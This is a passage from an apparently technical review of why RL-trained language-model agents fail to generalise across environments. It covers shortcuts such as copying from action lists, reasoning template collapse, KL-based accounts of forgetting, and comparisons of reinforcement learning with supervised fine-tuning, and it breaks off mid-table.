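Some of these losses may come from shortcuts, which are habits that earn reward by relying on a consistent feature of the training environment, such as the exact names of its commands or a menu that appears at every turn. These habits fail in environments without that feature. An agent that uses a shortcut still completes its training tasks as intended, along with new tasks from the same environment, so in-domain tests don't reveal the shortcut.

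### The argument

Suppose an agent trains in environment $i$ to increase $J_i$, its policy's average reward over that environment's training tasks. Suppose also that every task in the environment has some feature $z$, and that a policy that relies on $z$ earns the same reward as one that ignores it whenever $z$ is present. The two policies then have the same $J_i$ and the same in-domain score, because the held-out tasks come from the same environment and also have $z$. In an environment without $z$, the policy that relies on it fails, while the other may succeed. The KL penalty can break the tie during training, but it favours whichever policy is closer to the initial one, which could be either.

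*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) predates today's language-model agents but makes the general version of this argument. It calls a training procedure underspecified when the procedure can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Its examples, from medical imaging to genomics, show that such models can behave very differently once deployed.

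The tie means that training could end with either policy. Whether it favours the shortcut depends on what works early in training.

### An invented example

Suppose two policies are trained on a text game that displays a list of valid commands at every turn. One, the list policy, chooses the listed command that shares the most words with the instruction. The other, the rule policy, ignores the list and works out a command from the room description and the rules of the game. After training, both complete 90% of the training tasks and 90% of the held-out ones. In a second game with the same rules but no list, the rule policy still completes 90% and the list policy completes none.

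The training set would need some tasks without the list to separate the two policies. If a tenth of the tasks lacked it, the list policy would complete 81% of all tasks, and its average reward would fall below the other policy's.

The model's early attempts decide which policy it learns. Suppose the untrained model follows the list in 30% of its rollouts and succeeds in 80% of those. In the other 70% it tries to apply the rules and succeeds only 20% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%, and the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.485. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

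$$A_{\text{list}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.38}{0.485} \approx +0.87, \qquad A_{\text{rules}} = \frac{0.20 - 0.38}{0.485} \approx -0.37$$

The update makes the model follow the list more often and apply the rules less often. The model then gets less practice with the rules, so it is less likely to become good at them. Once the list policy succeeds almost every time, most groups contain only successes and produce no reward signal, so nothing pushes the model to learn the rules.

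By the same arithmetic, reward would have favoured the rules if the model had been better at using them at the start. Reward favours whichever method works soonest on the training tasks. That method is a shortcut only when a shortcut is easier to find than a method that works more widely.

### Agents that tie and then part

Real agents can show the same pattern. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the names of an environment's commands, for instance from "click" to "press", but kept the tasks and the commands' effects and written descriptions the same. In WebShop, GPT-3.5 scored 46.0 with the original names, and Agent-FLAN, a model fine-tuned on recordings of other agents' attempts, scored 46.1. When synonyms replaced the names, GPT-3.5 rose to 56.4 and Agent-FLAN fell to 13.6.

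These two models differ in many other ways, so comparing one model before and after fine-tuning is more informative. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's ALFWorld score from 46 to 51, but when the command names were replaced with synonyms, it lowered the score from 47 to 36.5. In one WebShop attempt, a fine-tuned agent kept writing "click" even after the environment replied that only "find" and "press" were valid.

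Gu and colleagues also replaced the names with meaningless symbols, but that test is harder to interpret because the symbols may make the task itself harder. GPT-5-mini, which had no such fine-tuning, fell from 36.2 to 1.3 in WebShop with the symbols.

All the fine-tuned agents in this experiment learned by imitating the exact words of their examples, which may encourage reliance on command names more than reinforcement learning does. The results show that equal scores can hide a shortcut, but not how often reinforcement learning produces one.

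### The BabyAI action list

The largest fall in Xi and colleagues' results was an 18-point drop in the 7B model's WebShop score after training in BabyAI, which they attribute to a shortcut. BabyAI is the only one of their five environments that lists the valid actions at every turn. In one of their examples, the agent is told to go to a yellow ball and given 15 actions, including "turn left", "pickup red ball 1" and "go to yellow locked door 1". None of them mentions the yellow ball, so the agent still has to search for it. Xi and colleagues think that relying on the list made the agent worse at reasoning over many steps and left it unable to produce the right actions in environments without one. They inferred this from the agents' behaviour and did not train an agent in BabyAI with the list removed.

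Their other scores don't fit the explanation well. The 3B model trained with the same list and got better at WebShop. The 7B model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld after BabyAI training, although those two environments also lack a list and check commands more strictly than WebShop does. An agent that could not write valid commands without a list should have done worse there.

The fall is probably not a fluke. Xi and colleagues also gave BabyAI training to 7B agents that had first trained in another environment. The WebShop score fell by 15.3 points for the agent trained first in TextCraft, 8.6 for the one from ALFWorld and 2.7 for the one from SearchQA. The score of the agent trained first in WebShop barely changed, going from 86.5 to 86.4. BabyAI training therefore seems to make the 7B model worse at WebShop unless it has already trained there.

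The failure analysis gives some support to the claim about reasoning over many steps. Contradictions, forgotten results and repeated steps made up about five times as large a share of WebShop failures for agents trained elsewhere as for agents trained in WebShop. If an agent failed because it no longer had its list, the failure would more naturally count as "action execution failure", which covers commands that the environment cannot interpret. But the comparison pools agents from all four other training environments, only one of which had a list, so it cannot show that BabyAI's list was the cause. Repetition also occurred without BabyAI training. In one SearchQA example, an agent trained in ALFWorld repeated nearly the same search and the same answer until it failed, whereas the agent trained in SearchQA refined its query and recovered.

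Two students ran the missing comparison in a 2026 course project. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in BabyAI, once with the list at every turn and once with only a few fixed example commands in the opening prompt. The BabyAI score rose from 27.3 to 32.1 with the list and to 32.3 without it. Both agents completed 1.3% of ALFWorld games, the same as the untrained model. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld at test time made no difference.

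The students also hid the list during BabyAI tests. The untrained model lost 8.5 points, the agent trained with the list lost 4.8, and the agent trained without it lost 4.2. Training seems to have made the model less dependent on the list. If training with the list had created a dependence, the agent trained that way should have lost the most.

This is still weak evidence against Xi and colleagues' explanation. A score of 1.3% in ALFWorld is one game in 80, which leaves almost no room to detect a loss. Each agent gained only about 5 points in BabyAI, compared with 24.7 points for Xi and colleagues' 3B model, and may not have trained enough to form a strong habit. The students trained only one agent per condition, and they did not use the 7B model or test in WebShop, where the disputed fall occurred. The cause of that fall is still unknown. To settle the question, someone would need to train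 the 7B model several times with the list and several times without it, then test every agent in WebShop.

Gu and colleagues' renaming test doesn't settle the question either. Renaming the commands lowered the scores of their four fine-tuned models by an average of 19 points in ALFWorld but only 4 in BabyAI. This suggests that BabyAI encourages little reliance on particular names, but an agent that doesn't rely on them could still need a list.

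### Training without written reasoning

Liu and colleagues found a clearer case in agents trained by reinforcement learning. These agents normally write out their reasoning before each command, so the researchers repeated the training runs without reasoning in either training or testing. The table gives success rates in per cent, first with reasoning and then without it. V1 is the initial policy with 20 steps of WebShop training, and V2 is the one prepared by supervised fine-tuning.

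| Initial policy and training environment | In-domain | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, ALFWorld | 73.0 → 77.0 | | 15.2 → 0.8 | 14.0 → 7.5 |
| V1, WebShop | 58.0 → 62.0 | 10.8 → 8.2 | | 12.8 → 17.8 |
| V1, Sokoban | 48.5 → 35.5 | 20.5 → 16.0 | 15.0 → 17.2 | |
| V2, ALFWorld | 82.5 → 73.2 | | 30.5 → 1.0 | 9.8 → 6.5 |
| V2, WebShop | 67.0 → 52.8 | 17.0 → 4.5 | | 9.0 → 12.5 |
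| V2, Sokoban | 49.8 → 74.8 | 20.0 → 9.2 | 34.0 → 25.8 | |
| V2, ScienceWorld | 38.2 → 35.5 | 19.8 → 6.2 | 35.8 → 32.5 | 12.0 → 14.0 |

The first row is close to the tie in the argument. Without reasoning, the agent succeeded slightly more often in ALFWorld (77.0% against 73.0%) but far less often in WebShop (0.8% against 15.2%). Anyone comparing only the in-domain scores would have chosen the agent without reasoning.

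Liu and colleagues argue that an agent without reasoning can do well by finding patterns specific to its training environment, and that having to reason step by step makes it less prone to such "shallow heuristics". In ALFWorld, an obvious candidate is copying commands, since the harness's prompt lists complete ones for the agent to choose from. That habit would not produce a useful search query in WebShop, where the agent has to compose its own. This is only a conjecture, but anyone with records of the failed attempts could check it.

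The experiment's starting scores come from models that were allowed to reason, so part of the collapse in WebShop performance might come from switching reasoning off rather than from training. That can't explain all of it, because agents trained in Sokoban without reasoning still succeeded on 17.2% and 25.8% of WebShop tasks. Something about ALFWorld training must also have contributed.

Elsewhere the effect is smaller and less consistent. Of the 15 cross-domain comparisons in the table, 11 were worse without reasoning and four were better, three of them in Sokoban. The paper's summary figures make the effect look larger, with relative drops of more than 200%. These percentages appear to be the additional loss without reasoning divided by the loss with reasoning. For example, V2 trained on Sokoban lost a total of 11.2 points across the other three environments with reasoning and 35.4 points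 without it. The difference, 24.2 points, is 216% of 11.2.

Written reasoning is also no guarantee that an agent pays attention to what it reads. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a failure they call template collapse, in which an agent writes fluent and varied reasoning that has little to do with the situation in front of it. Let $X$ be what the agent reads and $Z$ the reasoning it writes. The total variety of the reasoning, $H(Z)$, has two parts:

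$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The term $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the agent's reasoning varies when it reads the same text repeatedly, and $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the text. Developers often monitor $H(Z \mid X)$ during training, but it can stay high while $I(X;Z)$ falls to zero.

To detect this, Wang and colleagues compute the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning under each of 64 prompts. If the reasoning depends on the input, the prompt that produced it should usually give it the highest probability. After a complete collapse, this happens only by chance, one time in 64. Across their experiments, an estimate of $I(X;Z)$ correlated at +0.39 with final task performance, whereas the usual measures of variety had slightly negative correlations.

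Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to tasks on which all attempts earn similar rewards. On these tasks, the reward has little effect on the update, but the KL penalty and any bonus for varied output remain as strong as before, and neither depends on whether the reasoning fits the task. When the team sorted tasks by how much their rewards varied, the reward's contribution to the update grew with the variation, while that of the other terms stayed flat. Training only on the tasks with more varied rewards made the reasoning depend more on the input and improved performance.

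### Which reasoning carries over

Even an agent that reasons well on its training tasks may reason differently on harder ones. Pang and Wang (2026) studied this with single-turn puzzles in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. In each puzzle, the model sees the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and must find inputs that produce a given output. One function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, and compares the last digit with the first. The inputs 20, 31 and 42 all produce the output 22.

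A model can solve such a puzzle by derivation, working backwards from the code to find that the two digits must differ by two. It can also use enumeration, guessing whole strings and checking each one. Enumeration works fairly well here, because 16 of the 100 two-digit strings are correct.

Pang and Wang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the first only on functions like this one, for which several inputs give the same output. For the second, half the training tasks used functions with exactly one correct input, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit. Both models reached 91–92% accuracy on held-out functions at the original level of difficulty. On functions that change the length of the string, the first model averaged 5.3% accuracy over three training runs and the second 21.7%. A language model classified 48.3% of the first model's answers and 93.3%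 of the second's as using derivation.

The first model used derivation in 85% of its in-domain answers, so, as Pang and Wang point out, it had not relied on a shortcut in training. But it often stopped using derivation when the puzzles became less familiar. The puzzles kept the same format, so this shift is much smaller than a move from a household to a shop, yet two models with the same in-domain score still performed differently after it.

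Their explanation begins with how reward credits individual steps. Let $p(s_t)$ be the probability that the model will eventually succeed from the point it has reached after $t$ tokens. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the advantage of the next token is

$$A(s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)$$

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but Pang and Wang show that with large groups its average update points in the same direction as if it had credited each token by this formula. A derivation step that determines several digits raises the chance of success a lot, while ruling out one guess hardly raises it. The difference is larger in puzzles with a single answer, where guessing almost never earns a reward because only one of the million possible six-digit strings is correct.

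The same formula helps explain shortcuts. Because $p$ is the probability of success on a training task, choosing a command from a displayed list earns as much credit as working out the same command from the rules. The credit would differ only if the list were sometimes missing.

Other changes that reduced the reward from enumeration also increased the use of derivation. Pang and Wang cut the maximum answer length from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 in one run and added restrictions on the digits in another. Adding more functions with several correct inputs did not have the same benefit. The model used derivation most often when three-quarters of the training puzzles had a single answer, but it was less accurate than with an even mix. In a sample of difficult puzzles, it made mistakes in carrying out the method in 32.8% of its answers, compared with 24.2% for the even mix.

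The benefit may extend slightly beyond the puzzles. On six maths benchmarks, the original model averaged 35.1%, the first trained model 35.9% and the second 39.8%. Much of the second model's gain comes from small tests, such as the 2023 AMC, a school maths competition, where it answered six more of the 40 questions correctly. On the three largest benchmarks, its score changed by −0.2, +1.5 and +2.3 points.

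The main results also come from a single model, which Pang and Wang chose because the puzzles suited its ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% in-domain after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after just 20 steps, so neither was well suited to studying a change of strategy. In their one experiment with an agent, which used Sokoban, success under ordinary training peaked at 24% and then fell below 10%, but it climbed to about 30% when half the puzzles had a strict move limit. The experiment tested whether training stayed stable in Sokoban and did not measure transfer to another environment.

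## Forgetting, and how reinforcement learning compares with supervised fine-tuning

Shortcuts can explain why practice in one environment brings little benefit in another, but they explain less well why most of Liu and colleagues' agents got worse at tasks they could already do. Learning to copy commands from a menu in a household game need not make an agent worse at shopping, unless the training also changes its shopping behaviour, as it often does.

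### One set of weights for every domain

A language model has no separate part for shopping and another for housework. The same parameters produce its words in every domain, so an update that improves its housework also changes, at least slightly, what it writes in a shop. Let $J_i$ be the average reward in the training environment and $J_j$ the average reward in some other environment. The gradient $\nabla J$ lists how fast a score changes with each parameter. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ along $\nabla J_i$, the other score changes by approximately

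$$\Delta J_j \approx \eta \, \nabla J_i \cdot \nabla J_j$$

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with gradients (3, 1) for the training environment and (−1, 1) for the other, and a step size of 0.01. One step would raise the training score $J_i$ by 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10 and change the other score $J_j$ by 0.01 × (−3 + 1) = −0.02. Training measures only $J_i$, so the fall in $J_j$ does not affect the reward, and the next update may lower $J_j$ again. If the two gradients pointed in similar directions, both scores would rise.

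### KL divergence and its two directions

Much of the research on forgetting measures how far training has moved a model, using the KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes $y$,

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that a model looking for an apple originally opens the fridge half the time and a drawer half the time, and that after training it opens the fridge 90% of the time. Then

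$$\text{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{trained}) = 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

$$\text{KL}(\text{trained} \,\|\, \text{original}) = 0.9 \ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

The results differ because the first averages over what the original model does and the second over what the trained model does. If the trained model opened the fridge 99% of the time, the values would be 1.61 and 0.64. If it never opened the drawer, the first would be infinite and the second only 0.69. The first therefore grows without limit as the trained model's probability of doing something the original model did approaches zero, while the second mainly penalises doing things that the original model rarely did.

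GRPO's KL penalty usually takes the second form, and GRPO computes it on the training tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that forgetting is changed behaviour on other tasks, which this penalty does not measure. When they trained vision-language models on a series of recent tasks, the penalty slowed learning on new tasks without preventing performance on old ones from falling.

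They also prove a limit on how much a model can forget. Let $D$ be the average KL divergence per token between the old and new models on the old task, $H$ the maximum number of tokens in a response, and $B$ the range of the reward. The average reward on the old task can change by at most $B\sqrt{HD/2}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, responses of 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002 per token, the limit is 0.1. With the same divergence per token and 10,000 tokens, which a long agent rollout can reach, the limit is 1. This is the full range of the reward, so the limit no longer constrains forgetting.

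### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning when both methods reach the same score on a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning on the language tasks, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning on maths and chemistry, they trained the model to imitate correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered abilities such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

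A lightly trained model forgets little but also learns little, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply after maths training. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with higher general scores but showed the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning.

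To find out what determines how much a model forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem that they could run hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network to label pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. During fine-tuning, any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so "8" was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. Many different labellings were therefore perfectly accurate. One set of supervised examples, for instance, labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. They measured forgetting by the network's accuracy on the clothing pictures.

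The loss on clothing followed the same curve for both training methods when plotted against KL(original ‖ trained), measured only on the digits. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL(trained ‖ original) accounted for 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34–58%. In the language models, KL(original ‖ trained) accounted for 71%. It is a convenient predictor because it requires no data from the old tasks, which are too numerous to list for a language model.

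To change the distance directly, the researchers also calculated the digit labels that would give perfect accuracy while keeping the network as close as possible to its original behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. In this small network, at least, forgetting depended on the network's final behaviour, not on the algorithm that produced it.

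### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on attempts sampled from the current model (on-policy data) and makes failed attempts less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two features separately on the chemistry questions. A method that learned only from the model's own correct attempts behaved like GRPO, while one that learned from fixed sets of right and wrong answers written by other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning. On-policy data therefore seemed to be the feature that mattered.

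Their theory offers a reason. Suppose a model answers A, B, C or D with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and only A and B are correct. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, KL(new ‖ original) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A model that imitated a teacher who always answers B would also always be correct, but its divergence would be ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

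A step of reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 moves the model towards the rescaled version of its current behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this step leads to the perfect policy closest to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. The proof covers a single choice followed by a reward, and it requires the set of possible policies to have a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. It also concerns KL(trained ‖ original), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(original ‖ trained). In the small network, the two predicted forgetting almost equally well. The researchers say they still cannot explain why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities.

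### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data with a different method. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game (Countdown), then measured the average fall in accuracy across the other tasks, a maths benchmark and two safety tests. For supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives changes in percentage points.

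| Model and training task | SFT: training task | SFT: other tasks | GRPO: training task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
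| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. The penalty therefore does not seem to be the main reason GRPO causes so little forgetting.

The result conflicts with a common intuition about KL divergence, which suggests that reinforcement learning should lose old abilities sooner than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(target ‖ model), which is mode-covering. It penalises the model for missing any part of the target distribution and so encourages it to spread its probability widely. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(model ‖ target), which is mode-seeking, so the model can concentrate on one part of the target and ignore the rest.

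Chen and colleagues tested the intuition in a simulation that represents old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves. When the model was a single bell curve, the intuition held, and the mode-seeking method forgot more. By the time the model had learned the new task, the mode-seeking method had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old curve, and the mode-covering method had lost 0.64. The order reversed when the model started with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one to adapt. The mode-covering method took probability from the old curve to cover the new target and lost 0.12 of the overlap. The mode-seeking method moved the second curve to the target and left the first almost untouched.

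A language model with many separate abilities is probably more like the two-curve case. Even in that case, the mode-seeking method began to forget when the new target was further away. The simulation therefore doesn't show that an agent would keep its existing abilities if its new training environment were very unlike anything in its earlier training.

### Where the explanation is incomplete

One of Chen and colleagues' experiments is hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*. Under that theory, fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers should cause little forgetting, because those answers follow the distribution closest to the original model's among all distributions that are always correct. When Chen and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU questions, its average accuracy on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 points under GRPO.

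The KL divergence from the original model was 39.3 after this fine-tuning and 4.1 after GRPO, even though the fine-tuning target was close to the original model. The theory describes the distribution that the examples come from, but the model made two passes over at most five fixed answers per question, so it could overfit them. Generating new answers from the current model at the start of each pass largely solved the problem, with little or no forgetting, which suggests that the examples need to be updated as the model changes.

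KL divergence was also a weaker predictor in these experiments. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52 across the models, methods and tasks that Chen and colleagues compared. GRPO training on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 70.6 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, more than the fine-tuning on MMLU answers did, yet the model's scores on other tasks rose slightly. Divergences from different tasks may not be comparable, for example because longer answers accumulate more divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found a similar problem with another measure of drift. Two training runs moved a model almost equally far by that measure, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

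On-policy data is not a complete explanation either. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) examines a method that trains a model on its own attempts, using a version of the same model with extra information as the teacher. This method moves the model further than necessary for a given success rate, because it trains the model to match the teacher's behaviour at each token rather than the nearest successful behaviour.

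Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the data source more cleanly. They trained small models to match the word probabilities of larger teachers, using text written by either the small model or the teacher, with everything else kept the same. The source of the text made little difference to forgetting. The learning rate mattered more. At a low rate, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, while at a rate five times higher it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points.

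A lower learning rate may not remove the gap between the two methods. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a range of rates for each method. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning at a low rate forgot less but could not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training. A teacher that gives a probability for every possible next word provides much more information than a single written answer, which may be why Piskorz and colleagues' models learned well at the low rate.

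### The claim that reinforcement learning generalises

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) distinguishes forgetting from backward transfer, in which new learning improves performance on earlier tasks. A training method can prevent forgetting without improving performance on other tasks. GRPO training on Countdown raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on that task by 60.4 points, but raised its average on other tasks by only 0.5.

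The slogan that reinforcement learning generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on tasks whose rules or pictures had changed since training. In the card game, the model combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings were all worth 10 in training, but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use words such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt stated the rule each time. Other tests changed the colour of the cards' suits or moved the navigation from New York to other cities. The table gives scores in per cent on the changed versions. For the new direction words, the score is the percentage of steps that were correct.

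| Task and change | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation as text, new direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, other suit colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
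| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score and supervised fine-tuning lowered every one. But the gains with new card values are slight, and the scores for other cities match 3, 14 and 2 successes out of 18, so that test was probably very small. The fall to 1.3% is too large to be a loss of navigation skill alone, because guessing among the few new direction words would score higher. The model probably kept writing compass directions, much as Gu and colleagues' fine-tuned agent kept writing "click".

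*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes this kind of failure largely to unvarying training prompts. If every example states the same rule, a model can learn to ignore it. When the examples included varied instructions and written reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks. However, Chu and colleagues also used a single rule in reinforcement learning, and their model still improved on the changed rule, so unvarying prompts do not fully explain the difference between the two methods.

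Chu and colleagues showed that an agent trained by reinforcement learning can cope better with new card colours, new cities and new direction words than one trained by supervised fine-tuning. New colours and cities are new instances of a familiar task, and new direction words are close to a change of harness. Chu and colleagues did not test whether training on cards helps with navigation.

### From maths to other subjects

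Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer between different kinds of work, though with single-turn models. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems, one using GRPO with rewards for correct final answers and the other by imitating a larger model's written reasoning. Each row of the table averages four benchmarks.

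| Benchmarks | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the second row, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Here reinforcement learning avoided forgetting and also improved performance on other tasks. Much of the gain on the other reasoning benchmarks comes from one planning benchmark, on which the original model scored 10.7% and both trained models scored above 65%. On the remaining three, reinforcement learning added an average of 9.5 points and supervised fine-tuning added 0.9.

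The model trained with reinforcement learning drifted less even on prompts unrelated to maths. On instruction-following prompts, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for another copy trained to imitate short answers without extended reasoning. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the copy trained to imitate full reasoning filled its response with words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Some of that copy's losses may therefore come from writing out its reasoning where a test expects a brief answer, rather than from missing knowledge.

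Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that scores outside maths fell slightly on average when they used GRPO on a model that had already learned to reason. Huan and colleagues started with a base model, which had not had the usual training in following instructions, so almost any practice at answering questions might have improved its scores on other tests.

The comparison also gave reinforcement learning more data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that GRPO typically learns from several attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning often gets only one correct answer. Training Qwen2.5-7B on maths using GRPO, with eight attempts per problem, raised its average on twelve benchmarks outside maths from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning with one answer per problem did worse, but it came close when given as many correct answers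 as reinforcement learning had seen, about 39,000. When roughly 98,000 incorrect attempts were added, supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

Hou and colleagues attribute this to rare problem-solving methods, which appear more often in larger datasets and which the fine-tuned models then applied to other subjects. Their best data mixture beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. Their results weaken the claim that imitation cannot generalise, but they don't show that developers can skip reinforcement learning.

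None of these comparisons used both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a text agent in one multi-turn environment and then tested it in others. The small losses under GRPO do not necessarily carry over to agents, because Liu and colleagues' agents lost far more under the same algorithm, possibly because their rollouts were long and small changes in each command had more chances to add up.

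### A supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning

Developers often use both methods in sequence. In Chu and colleagues' card game, reinforcement learning failed without a supervised stage first, because the original model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the program could not extract an answer. But when the supervised stage ran too long, later reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the changed rule.

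Liu and colleagues compared their two initial policies to see how such a warm-up affects later forgetting. V1 had no warm-up, and V2 was warmed up on ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop but not Sokoban. The table shows success rates before and after further reinforcement learning, with the relative change in brackets. It omits WebShop scores after ALFWorld training because the paper gives conflicting figures for them.

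| Trained in, tested in | Test environment in warm-up? | V1, no warm-up | V2, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 (−56.4%) | 38.3 → 34.0 (−11.2%) |
| Sokoban, ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 (−20.5%) | 21.9 → 20.0 (−8.7%) |
| WebShop, ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 (−58.1%) | 21.9 → 17.0 (−22.4%) |
| ALFWorld, Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 (+12.0%) | 14.1 → 9.8 (−30.5%) |
| WebShop, Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 (+2.4%) | 14.1 → 9.0 (−36.2%) |

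Skills covered by the warm-up survived better. The ALFWorld and WebShop examples were the model's own rollouts, with failures left in, so Liu and colleagues suggest that mere exposure to an environment can make a skill more durable. The relative changes overstate the benefit for ALFWorld after Sokoban training, where V1 and V2 ended with almost the same score and V2 lost less only because it had started lower. The WebShop comparison is also uneven, because V1 had learned that skill just before the experiment.

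After the warm-up, V2 scored slightly higher than V1 on Sokoban, so the warm-up alone did not erase the skill. The score fell only after reinforcement learning in another environment, by four or five points, or about a third of the starting score of 14.1%.

Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the warm-up and including as many domains as possible when the agent's eventual tasks are unknown. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the benefit of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning as conditional, and cites evidence that models from early in the supervised stage make better starting points than later ones.

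## Which properties of a training environment help elsewhere

Developers can choose where an agent trains, even if they cannot predict where people will use it. If some environments damage other skills less than others do, and the reason can be measured, developers could select or build environments accordingly. Liu and colleagues looked for such a reason in their four environments and propose two properties, the amount of text in each state and the length of the plan that a task requires. CoreCraft's makers, who built a simulated company for training agents, instead credit realistic tasks designed by experts.

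### State richness and planning complexity

State information richness is the volume of information an agent has to read to find what matters for its next action. Liu and colleagues measure it by the average number of characters in a state. Planning complexity is the difficulty of composing a long sequence of actions, which they measure by average rollout length. Both averages come from 128 rollouts per environment by V2, the initial policy prepared with supervised fine-tuning. Rollouts could last up to 50 steps, and every failure counted as 50 steps, so average rollout length rises both when solutions are longer and when the agent fails more often.

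| Environment | Characters per state | Steps per rollout |
|---|---|---|
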